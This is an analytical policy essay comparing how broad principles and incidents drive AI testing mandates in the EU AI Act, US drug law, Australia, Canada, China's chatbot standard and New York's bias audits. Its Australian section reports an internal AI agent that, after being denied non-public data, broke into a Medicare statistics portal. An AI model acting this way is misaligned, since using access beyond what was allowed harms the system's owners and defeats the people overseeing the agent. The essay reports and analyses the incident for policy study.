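| Human agency and oversight | Article 14: people must be able to oversee a high-risk system and stop it | Respect for dignity and personal autonomy in general |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity; Article 9: risk management, including tests | Very little |
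| Privacy and data governance | Article 10: quality and governance of data | Privacy as a general principle, since data protection law already covers it |
| Transparency | Articles 11–13: documentation, logs and instructions; Article 50: telling people they are dealing with AI | Explainability as a general principle |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, in part: checking data for bias | Diverse development teams and inclusive design |
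| Societal and environmental well-being | Little, apart from a duty on makers of general-purpose models to document energy use | Environmental sustainability, benefit to all human beings |
| Accountability | No article of that name; Article 17 makes providers assign responsibilities to managers and staff | The word itself, without a definition |

None of the seven disappeared completely. Four became articles in recognisable form, fairness was reduced mostly to a check on data, well-being became largely voluntary, and accountability was split up.

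A duty to apply the principles to *all* AI systems did drop out. The legal affairs committee of the European Parliament (2022) proposed a recital about general principles "building on" the seven. The full Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for an article. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an official summary of its position, everyone covered by the law "should make every effort" to follow the principles. bpv Grigorescu's *New amendments to the proposal for a regulation on artificial intelligence*, a law firm's summary, lists six principles and leaves out accountability.

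The negotiators removed that article. They instead listed all seven in recital 27 as "non-binding ethical principles", recommended them as a basis for voluntary codes, and defined every one except accountability. Most likely, they moved Parliament's six definitions into the recital and added accountability back to the list without defining it.

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, using metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. For example, one supplier of hiring software could set a threshold of shortlisting women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, while another could choose 95%. In the 2024 text, this testing requirement is the second degree of obligation, and technical standards are still to come.

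The European Union modelled the testing duty in its high-risk rules on product laws of 2008, under which manufacturers check their goods before sale and regulators monitor the market afterwards. The ethics guidelines had little influence on the form of this duty. European legislators required tests of lifts without needing a broad term like "trustworthy". Supporters of broad wording can fairly answer that everyone knows how a lift fails, while a hiring tool can fail in many ways, so legislators needed an agreed list of what to look for. On this view, the guidelines supplied that list.

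Industry members of the expert group successfully pushed to remove the term "red lines" from the guidelines. The Act nevertheless prohibits social scoring, and it bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except in listed situations. The vague guidelines evidently didn't stop legislators from adding these bans later, but a compromise that avoided bans can hardly have produced them.

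Members of the European Parliament tabled more than 3,000 amendments to the AI Act, so agreement on the word "trustworthy" had not settled the details. Parliament passed the Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. Such a large majority is consistent with the view that broad wording helps to build coalitions, but the vote doesn't show how many members supported the Act because of the word. The law professor Nathalie Smuha points out that regulators elsewhere mostly issued guidelines and recommendations. Many of them also wanted AI to be "trustworthy", so the word alone was not enough to produce a law.

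### What the word lost abroad

Stix traced how other governments adopted the term. Her first concern is that people mix up the word's five meanings, and so confuse technology that deserves trust with technology that only seems to deserve it.

The confusion reached the draft law, where the Commission's proposed ban on social scoring referred to scoring people's "trustworthiness". ALLAI, an organisation founded by three members of the expert group, objected that the word was too vague there and asked what a person's trustworthiness was. When legislators needed a prohibition that a court could apply, they replaced the word in the final ban with references to people's social behaviour and personal characteristics.

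Her other concern is that the term loses its definition when governments copy it. Within the EU, Czechia, Luxembourg, Malta and the Netherlands adopted the concept. The OECD's recommendation matched many, but not all, of the seven requirements. The G20 group of large economies then borrowed from the OECD in 2019 without defining the term. In 2021 the EU and the United States jointly promised to develop "trustworthy AI" and cited the OECD, although the EU had its own, fuller guidelines. President Trump's December 2020 order uses the term in its title but does not explain it concretely.

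Stix compares this to the game of telephone and suggests writing "trustworthy AI™" for the original concept. No law limits who may call an AI system trustworthy, so companies can use the term as marketing. She relies on a selection of documents and calls her American comparison preliminary, but the G20 and EU–US examples are easy to follow.

Stix thinks Canada's draft AI law of 2022 clearly followed the EU's proposal, because it placed requirements on a select group of "high-impact" systems. Unlike the G20, which copied only an adjective, Canadian drafters could copy a duty together with its content. If that pattern is general, broad wording helps mainly where somebody has already defined the terms.

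### Acceptable risk and trust

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object that EU law treats an AI system as trustworthy if its risks are acceptable. They reviewed research on trust in institutions and in public-sector AI, and concluded that the EU has a simplistic idea of trust and oversells what its law can achieve. Citizens might distrust a system that meets the law's requirements, or trust one that doesn't deserve it.

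They were writing about the draft, but the final text supports their main point. Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, and providers make that judgement first. A provider might consider it acceptable for a benefits office's software to wrongly flag one claimant in 200 for fraud, but a claimant who can't reach anyone to correct the mistake still has good reason not to trust the office.

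Bareis (2024), in *The trustification of AI*, adds that the EU's rules do not define trust. He finds the reasoning slightly circular, since AI seems to count as trustworthy because the EU has regulated it. He also writes that the Act's conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale, builds on the experts' 2020 assessment list. This overstates the link, because assessors check a system against the binding articles, and the list remains a voluntary aid that covers many of the same subjects.

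Stix's remark about aircraft suggests a reply, although she didn't write it as one. Passengers want to know that a plane has passed its tests, and she thinks the EU should aim for systems that work as designed and stay within the law, whatever people feel about them. If so, regulators are right to test for acceptable risk, and the only mistake is the label "trustworthy". This is a reasonable defence of the tests, but accepting it means accepting that the word contributed little to their content.

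### "Safe" and "effective" in American drug law

A pair of adjectives in American drug law did lead to strict tests. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling a new drug. The FDA could refuse an application that lacked "adequate tests" of whether the drug was safe. If the agency did not act within 60 days, the company could normally start selling. Congress did not require proof that the drug worked.

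In the Drug Amendments of 1962, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug was effective through "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Companies also had to wait for the FDA's approval before selling the drug. In 1970 the FDA defined "well-controlled" in regulations that required trials to compare treated patients with a control, such as a group taking a placebo or another drug. A manufacturer challenged the FDA's approach, and the Supreme Court upheld the regulations in 1973.

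For 24 years, the law required drugs to be "safe" without creating a general duty to run controlled trials. When "effective" was added, the law also defined the evidence needed to show it, and controlled trials became the normal requirement within about a decade. The FDA also reviewed drugs it had allowed onto the market on safety alone, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective.

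This suggests that the definition, rather than the pair of words, produced the trials. The comparison is imperfect because some FDA reviewers had weighed effectiveness before 1962, since patients have no reason to accept the dangers of a drug that does nothing. "Adequate" is also hardly more precise than "safe", and officials took eight years to spell out what it required. They could enforce their interpretation because they had the power to keep a drug off the market. Without that power, the definition might have ended up like the seven requirements of 2019, which were detailed but optional.

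The AI Act of 2024 looks more like the 1938 drug law than the 1962 one. Providers must test, but the statute doesn't specify what evidence is sufficient. It is weaker than the 1938 law in one respect, because providers of most high-risk systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves and no agency reviews an application first.

### Tracing a test back to a word

If broad wording makes binding tests possible, later tests should be traceable through the documents to earlier wording. A similar list of topics is weak evidence of such a link, because almost everyone writes similar lists. Kennedy-Mayo and Gord (2024), in *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024*, compared the EU experts' 2019 guidelines with those of the OECD and the American standards agency NIST, and found nine shared characteristics, including fairness, privacy and security. A drafter who had not read the EU guidelines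 would probably have thought of those too.

Citations and shared oddities can show that one text drew on another. Recital 27 of the EU AI Act lists seven principles but defines only six, a sign that it was copied from the EU's ethics guidelines, though the recital has no legal force. For the Act's articles, the evidence is the explicit reference to the guidelines and the close match in subjects. This is good evidence that the guidelines' wording shaped the Act's requirements, but not that it shaped the metrics, which the Act leaves to providers and later technical standards.

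If the view is right, tests should also come first for the subjects that the earlier words covered, and a government that abandons its phrase should find it harder to continue the testing work built on it. A strict testing duty that wasn't based on the earlier words would be evidence against the view. The Act may already contain one, since it requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to attack their own models to find weaknesses and document the results. The seven requirements mention resilience, but neither they nor the Commission's 2021 proposal singled out these models. Legislators added the duty during the negotiations.

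## The view that incidents, not wording, bring about testing

According to the third explanation, governments usually require testing in response to an accident, a new capability or public alarm, and that event also determines which harm the tests cover. On this view, the adjectives in a strategy are just a label for whatever officials end up doing. For example, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while European legislators were still negotiating the AI Act. The legislators later added the requirement that developers run adversarial tests on their most powerful models, although the word "trustworthy" had stayed the same throughout.

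### Policy windows and focusing events

The argument draws on research into how subjects reach a government's agenda. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used 247 interviews about American health and transport policy to describe three largely independent streams: problems that people want solved, proposals that specialists have worked out, and politics, such as elections and the public mood. A new policy becomes likely when the three come together, in what he called a policy window. Windows tend to close quickly, so people with a finished proposal have an advantage over those who start drafting after the crisis.

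In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied crises such as earthquakes, hurricanes and oil spills. He defines a "focusing event" as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that worse may come, and affects a particular place or community. Officials and the public also learn of it at almost the same time. Birkland found that such events lead to more change when an organised group of experts is ready to use them.

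American drug law fits this research fairly well. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, which contained a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people. The following year Congress passed the law requiring "adequate tests" of safety. In 1962 news spread that the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, and Congress amended the law within months. But thalidomide was unsafe, and the best-known new requirement was proof that drugs work. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug prices and useless medicines since 1959, and his bill was already in Congress when the scandal broke.

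An incident can therefore determine when a mandate arrives without determining what it requires. The strong version of the view is that the incident determines both the timing and the content of the test. The weaker version is that it determines only the timing, and the content comes from whatever draft is available, which may well elaborate an old paired phrase.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) applies normal accident theory, which holds that sufficiently complex systems will inevitably fail severely at some point. If so, every government may eventually have an incident that gives it an opening to introduce testing. Australia is a good place to examine both versions, because its government wrote a detailed proposal for testing, dropped it, and then had an incident.

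### Australia's guardrails, 2023 to 2025

Australia's industry department began its consultation with the paired phrase already in the title of its June 2023 discussion paper, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*. The paper drew more than 500 submissions. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, the consultation found that existing laws were inadequate for the risks of AI.

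In September 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, published a proposals paper with ten mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI. He said people want to know there are protections "if things go off the rails", in a statement that AMTIL, a manufacturing industry body, reprinted in *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. The proposals paper offered three legal options: changing existing laws one by one, passing a framework law to change them together, or passing a single AI Act.

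Guardrail 4 would have required organisations to "test AI models and systems to evaluate model performance" and "monitor the system once deployed". Guardrail 10 would have required conformity assessments to show compliance with the guardrails, and developers could in some cases have carried out these assessments themselves. Neither guardrail set a metric or a pass mark, so the proposal would have put Australia at the second degree of obligation. The proposal covered sensitive uses such as hiring. It also covered general-purpose models, because nobody can list in advance everything a general-purpose model might do.

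On the same day, the government published a voluntary standard with nearly the same list, but the mandatory version never reached Parliament. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended against mandatory guardrails to avoid discouraging innovation, according to the law firm White & Case's *Australian AI Update* (2026).

On 2 December 2025 the government released a National AI Plan. It aimed for leadership in "responsible, inclusive and innovative" AI, according to the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026). In the safety chapter, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the government made established laws the foundation for dealing with AI and promised to respond to challenges "as they arise". It also announced an AI Safety Institute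 to monitor and test AI capabilities, but mentioned no power to demand a model from a developer. The ADM+S Centre complained that ministers had abandoned the guardrails "with almost no explanation".

The approving words stayed in use after the guardrails were dropped. The same chapter promotes "safe, secure and responsible AI" and "safe, ethical innovation". The second phrase also appears in the British government's summary of its 2017 Budget. Australia's vocabulary barely changed between 2023 and 2025, so it can't explain why the country's plans for testing went from an open question to a draft duty and back to a voluntary arrangement.

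Incidents don't explain Australia's guardrails very well either. The arrival of ChatGPT probably prompted the 2023 consultation, but no Australian accident led to the guardrails or to their removal. Economic advice and a wish to attract investment seem to have mattered more.

### The Medicare portal breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient-level records or personal information.

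Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in Parliament, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Almost a month later, OpenAI emailed the public tip-off address of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Agency staff found the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the new AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

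Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, as Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*. Three other government systems were potentially affected. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, also reported the disclosure on 24 September.

On Birkland's definition, the focusing event was therefore the disclosure in September. In June nobody in the Australian government knew that anything had happened.

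### The July speech came first

The order of events matters, because Albanese had already announced mandatory AI standards in July.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent breaches the Medicare statistics portal |
| 15 July | Albanese announces mandatory national AI standards |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
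| 18 September | A consultation on the standards opens |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The breach becomes public |
| 10 November | Albanese announces six duties for frontier AI companies |

The speech came ten weeks before the public heard of the breach, and eight weeks before OpenAI told anyone in the Australian government. So the breach can't have caused Australia's turn from voluntary to mandatory rules.

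In his speech *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese promised "clear, consistent and mandatory" standards and a bill early in 2027. Large data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out, and artists would keep control over the use of their work in training AI. He wanted to build public trust and protect national security, but he didn't mention testing models. Information Age called the speech a "significant policy pivot". The law professor Kimberlee Weatherall told the publication she was not surprised, because "merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot". Her explanation is closer to the complaint about ethics washing than to the view that incidents bring about testing.

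Ministers published a list of AI safety priorities the following week. Capital Brief counted five areas, including a "digital duty of care" for AI companies, privacy reform and safety at work, but no duty to have models tested.

The September consultation is harder to interpret. The announcement from the Prime Minister's department (PM&C), *Have your say on the future of AI training and infrastructure* (2026), listed topics such as energy, water and workforce skills. But PM&C's consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), also had a chapter of conditions for AI training. According to Neely's *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law* (2026), these included safety conditions and incident reporting for frontier models. The government had therefore proposed a duty to report incidents about a day before the Prime Minister's office learned of one.

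The breach more plausibly changed which companies the rules would cover. The September conditions applied to companies training large models within Australia, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). OpenAI presumably ran its agent overseas, so those conditions would not have covered it. By November the government wanted standards for all frontier AI companies operating in the country, wherever they trained their models.

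### Six duties and ten guardrails

Albanese announced the new duties on 10 November, less than seven weeks after he disclosed the breach. *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (So, 2026) lists all six duties. The table shows them alongside the 2024 guardrails.

| Duty announced in 2026 | Nearest guardrail of 2024 | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at all stages of development and deployment | 3: protect AI systems and manage data | Names the development stage |
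| Identify and reduce major risks from models | 2: manage risks | Little |
| Tell the government about cybersecurity incidents | None | New |
| Permit independent assessment of models | 4: test and monitor; 10: assess conformity | The developer can't be its own assessor |
| Publish and maintain safety and security frameworks | 1: publish an accountability process | Narrower subject |
| Respond to changing standards and rules | None | New |

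Four of the six are fairly similar to items in the 2024 text, which favours the modest version of the view. But almost every government that writes about AI asks for risk management and some form of published process, so the overlap is weak evidence of copying. The phrase "safety and security frameworks" probably came from the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose models, which calls for companies to have a "Safety and Security Framework". The list in the Australian proposals paper has no similar term.

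The guardrails the government dropped are more informative than those it kept. In 2024 it also wanted human oversight, notices to people dealing with AI, a way to challenge decisions, sharing of information along the supply chain, and record-keeping. None of the six duties covers these. The breach was a security failure, and the government kept roughly the guardrails that concern safety and security. It dropped those that would help a rejected job applicant, which the word "responsible" might have covered.

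Some of that material is coming from other laws. Neely notes that from 10 December 2026, organisations under the Privacy Act must say in their privacy policies when they use a computer program to make, or substantially help make, decisions that could significantly affect someone. People will be able to find out that a program is involved, but the requirement doesn't oblige anyone to test the program.

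Ministers and reporters presented the November duties as the government's response to the breach, as in White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the incident. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) highlights those on mandatory reporting and criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Defence Minister Richard Marles argued for outside testing, telling reporters it was important to have "independent assessment of AI models", according to an AFP report in The Straits Times, *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026).

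The reporting duty closely matches what went wrong, since OpenAI took almost three months to tell anyone. The match is less clear for independent assessment. Chetan Arora, a software engineering researcher at Monash University, called the duties a good first step but only half the job in The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026). He sees the breach as a failure of permissions, in which an agent with a vague goal was denied access and improvised. He would require companies to document what each agent may do unsupervised, and to make it stop and report back whenever a system denies it access.

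An outside evaluator could test for that behaviour by giving an agent research tasks in which some of the data is off limits, and counting how often it tries to break in. But the behaviour may be rare. If an agent attempted a break-in on one task in 10,000, an evaluator who ran 500 tasks would have about a 5% chance of seeing at least one attempt, and would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance. The evaluator would also need access to the right model. OpenAI's agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, so an assessment limited to released products would not have examined it.

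None of this is law yet. The government plans to include the duties in the standards legislation that Albanese promised in July, and a new regulator would enforce them with significant penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that ministers had set no date for introducing the legislation. At the end of November, the government still planned to legislate in early 2027. Until Parliament acts, Australia stays at the first degree of obligation for frontier models. A duty to permit independent assessment would be a testing mandate, but it would reach the third degree only if the regulator also prescribed the method.

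So Australia was already moving toward binding rules before the breach, but the breach very probably added independent assessment to them and extended them to foreign developers. In this case, as with Kefauver's bill, a government was already preparing legislation, largely about money and markets, when a scandal gave the legislation a safety purpose.

### Incidents that led to no mandate

Anyone who argues that accidents produce tests also has to explain the accidents that didn't, such as Australia's Robodebt scheme. From 2015, this automated scheme estimated welfare recipients' incomes by averaging annual tax data, then demanded repayment of debts that often did not exist. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The scheme used simple arithmetic rather than AI, but a test on past cases would have quickly exposed the error.

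A royal commission reported on Robodebt in July 2023, a month after the "safe and responsible" paper came out. It recommended a legal framework for automation in government services and a body to audit that automation. Three years later, the priorities that Capital Brief listed included a framework for automated decision-making, which the Attorney-General was to develop.

Robodebt did far more harm than the Medicare breach, which exposed no patient records as far as OpenAI could tell. The government's response may have depended on who was to blame, since ministers could impose duties on a foreign company after the breach but would have had to impose them on their own departments after Robodebt.

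Public alarm over sexual deepfakes, fake images that put a real person's face on a naked body, led to binding rules. The government criminalised sharing the images without consent and relied on enforceable industry codes to regulate the online services that carry them. It could also have required developers to test how often their image generators comply with requests for such pictures, but it did not.

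The same pattern appears outside Australia. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Three years later the American road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving, but it set no test that a self-driving car had to pass. Reporting is easier for a government to set up than testing, because an official only has to define an incident and collect the reports, while a test requires a definition of success. Britain's ministers, who had seen the same run of AI hacking incidents in 2026 as their Australian colleagues, rejected mandatory testing in December.

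Supporters of the view can explain each exception by saying that no suitable bill was ready, that the government was the culprit, or that punishment suited the harm better than a test. These explanations are plausible, but they were all offered after the fact. Kingdon's theory has the same weakness, because a policy window is much easier to recognise once a law has passed.

### What the view predicts

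A useful test of this view needs a time limit and a list of incidents compiled by someone who didn't know how governments responded. If the view is right, new testing duties should cluster in the year or two after a well-publicised incident or a leap in capability, and few should appear in quiet periods. They should also cover the harm that occurred, whatever adjectives the strategy used. For example, a scandal over biased hiring software should lead to fairness tests even in a country that promised "secure" AI.

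If incidents bring about testing, countries that use the same phrase but have different accidents should adopt different tests, and countries that have the same accident should adopt similar ones. The view would be hard to defend if a government introduced a demanding test without a prior incident, or responded to a security breach with a bias test because it had already drafted one.

Australia's bill will be an early check on whether the Medicare breach shaped the content of the rules as well as their timing. By 2027 the breach will no longer be news, and companies will have had months to lobby. If the breach did shape the content, the bill should let outsiders examine internal agents like the one that broke into the portal, as well as the models that companies sell.

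## Early tests under broad wording in Canada, China and New York

More than three years after its "safe and responsible" discussion paper, Australia still has no testing mandate for AI. Other governments started with equally vague wording but introduced numerical measures sooner. Canadian federal departments have had to score new automated decision systems since 2020. New York City employers have had to publish bias statistics for hiring software since 2023, and China has had pass marks for chatbots since early 2024. Vague wording therefore doesn't always delay testing. It is less clear that the wording helped, because all three governments took their measures from elsewhere.

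### Canada's questionnaire

In 2018 Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, which writes administrative rules for federal departments, drafted a white paper on "responsible" AI in government. A binding rule, the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, took effect in April 2019, according to *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a page on GCWiki, the federal government's wiki. The directive applies to systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020 (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, 2021), so they had a year to prepare.

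The Directive covers software that makes or supports decisions affecting people's rights, privileges or interests. According to GCWiki, its drafters wanted automated decisions to be compatible with administrative law, whose principles include transparency, legality and procedural fairness. Canadian courts had applied those principles to human officials for decades, so the drafters did not need a theory of responsibility.

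The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire, before they put a system into use, and to publish the results. An older version of the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation. The risk questions cover topics such as the type of decision, the algorithm and the data. The current version, the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, also covers how long a decision's effects last and whether they can be reversed.

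Each answer carries points. The tool adds up the risk points and uses their percentage of the maximum to place the system in one of four impact levels. If a department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, for steps such as consulting its privacy office and documenting data quality, the tool reduces the risk score by 15%.

| Level | Score | Outside review | Who may decide | Special approval |
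|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The software alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | At least one expert | The software alone | None |
| III | 51–75% | At least one expert | A person makes the final decision | Head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two experts | A person makes the final decision | Treasury Board |

The higher levels also bring duties to train staff and to have a backup plan in case the system fails.

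Suppose a department wants software to decide applications for a disability benefit, and the risk questions are worth 200 points in total (an invented round number). The department's answers add up to 108 points, or 54%, which is Level III. The team then consults the privacy office, writes a plan for checking its data and names an accountable manager, and these answers earn 80% of the mitigation points. That reduces the risk score by 15%, to 91.8 points, or 46%, which is Level II. At Level III a person had to make the final decision on each application, but at Level II the software may make it alone, even though the software hasn't changed.

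The assessment's main weakness as a test is that it scores what a department writes about a system, without requiring anyone to run the system. A program that wrongly rejects one applicant in five gets the same score as one that wrongly rejects one in 500 if the two departments give the same answers.

A questionnaire is a reasonable check on conduct, which is what "responsible" mostly describes. *Trust Issues* (Toney-Wails, Curlee and Probasco, 2024) compared policy documents from five countries and found that only Canada and Britain set out who is accountable when a government agency uses AI. In Canada, it is the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone they name.

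The Directive does contain a duty to test, separate from the questionnaire. Departments must have a process for checking their data for unintended bias before launch and must monitor outcomes afterwards, but they choose the method. That puts Canada at the second degree of obligation. The assessment looks more like the fourth degree because it has a fixed method and thresholds with consequences, but it grades a project's expected impact.

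Outsiders can't easily work out how many departments comply. They can count the published assessments, but a missing one might mean that the system predates April 2020, that it is exempt as a national security system, or that the department ignored the rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The secretariat has kept revising the rule and by 2024 was on a fourth review.

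Canada is modest evidence against the view that vague wording delays tests, since its early test was mostly a questionnaire. The case also fits poorly with the view about incidents, because no well-known Canadian AI accident preceded the Directive. It fits better with the view that broad wording helps produce binding rules, although officials took the word's meaning from administrative law.

### What *anquan* came to mean in China

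China's 2017 plan uses the word *anquan*, which means both "safe" and "secure" and is the second half of the Chinese terms for "national security" and "cybersecurity". An official who promises *anquan* AI might therefore mean that it won't cause accidents, that hackers can't break into it, or that it won't threaten the state.

China set pass marks for chatbots more than six years after the plan and 15 months after the release of ChatGPT. Their legal basis was the Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment from providers whose services can shape public opinion or mobilise people, a category regulators had already used for internet services in 2018.

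The national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, then specified what the assessment should contain. Its first draft, open for consultation until 25 October 2023, had 31 categories of risk, according to Digital Policy Alert. The committee released the final version, TC260-003, in February 2024. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the standard for the assessment in Article 17.

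China's TC260 used "security" in its own English title for *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, mostly chose "safety" because they thought the document was mainly about accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. A reader would probably guess the document's list of risks wrong from either word alone.

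| Group of risks | Number of risks | Fewest test questions for each |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values", such as subversion, separatism, pornography and false information | 8 | 50 |
| Discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health | 9 | 50 |
| Commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets | 5 | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and invasion of privacy | 7 | 20 |
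| Inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | 20 |

Providers must build banks of test questions on these risks, draw random samples from them, and count the results. They must also sample the training data.

| What the provider tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of the 31 risks |
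| Training data, checked by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% free of the 31 risks |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | At least 90% free of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | At most 5% refused |

The requirement in the last row prevents a chatbot from passing by refusing every question, which would earn it full marks on the two tests above but make it useless. TC260 requires questions that the model should not refuse, including some about China's political system and history. A chatbot can still meet this requirement by giving the approved answer.

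Providers check the model's answers by hand, with a list of keywords and with classification software, and each check has a 90% pass mark. Sampling error makes that mark less strict than it looks. If a chatbot gives acceptable answers 89% of the time, a sample of 1,000 questions would contain 890 acceptable answers on average, with a standard deviation of about 10 (the square root of 1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11). The chatbot needs 900 to pass, which is about one standard deviation above its average, so it will pass about one time in six. A chatbot with a true rate of 91% will fail about one time in eight.

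Those odds assume the questions come from a very large pool. If the bank has only 2,000 questions, the tester draws half of them, and a chatbot that handles exactly 89% of the bank acceptably will pass only about one time in eleven. But the sampling clauses don't stop a provider from drawing a new sample. A provider with a one-in-six chance each time has about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once in six attempts.

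The single percentage also doesn't show where the failures are. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a provider could include just 20 on each of the seven risks to other people's rights, for a total of 140, or 7% of the bank. The chatbot could get all 140 wrong, defaming people and giving away their private details, and still pass if it did well on everything else.

Providers have a lot of control over the test because they write the questions and may do the assessment themselves, as long as the people in charge sign the report. A provider that misses a mark must explain why, and the report's overall conclusion is then that it "partially" met the requirements. The provider submits the report when it files its service with the authorities, who decide what happens next.

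In April 2025 the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China turned the document into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect that November. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets the 90% pass mark for answers in its main text. It moves the sizes of the question banks, the samples and the refusal rates to an appendix labelled "for reference", but leaves the numbers unchanged. The "T" in "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, so the legal pressure comes from the filing process. In its introduction to the translation, CSET questions how far officials can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing so fiercely.

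China reached the fourth degree of obligation for chatbots in 2024, when it prescribed a test method and a pass mark. Tests of answer content remain at that level after the 2025 changes, but refusal tests are now closer to official advice.

The dates support the view that incidents and new capabilities prompt testing, but ChatGPT's release doesn't explain what the tests cover. TC260 took the category "illegal and unhealthy information" from existing rules on online content, which list 11 illegal and nine unhealthy types. Chinese officials were already policing websites for this content before chatbots could write it. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* concludes that the 2024 draft of the national standard focused mainly on content the Communist Party finds objectionable.

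China's 2025 standard sets a pass mark for political and social content, where people disagree far more about what counts as a failure than they do in security. Chinese officials could set it because they didn't need everyone to agree. The standard also calls for providers to look for hidden backdoors in their models and monitor for injection attacks, but the assessor mostly checks this by reading documents and logs. On the delay view, the "secure" half of *anquan* should have got numbers first.

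### New York City's bias audits

New York's law centers on the single word "bias" rather than a paired phrase. The word is also broad, but the city defined it narrowly. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) covers software that employers use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says it began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

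The auditor's main job is to calculate an *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool selects 60 of 200 men and 36 of 180 women. The rates are 30% and 20%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20 / 0.30, or about 0.67. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median as its selection rate.

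American employers already knew this ratio from the four-fifths rule, a federal rule of thumb under which a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination and a reason to look further. The tool in the example, at 0.67, would fall below that threshold. But Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so the employer could publish the ratio and keep using the tool.

The law therefore belongs at the third degree of obligation, although it leaves part of the method open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) points out that the city's rules leave the auditor to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors have used that freedom badly. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found audits that tested a tool on made-up applicants whose scores came from a random number generator, so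 the results gave no information about the tool.

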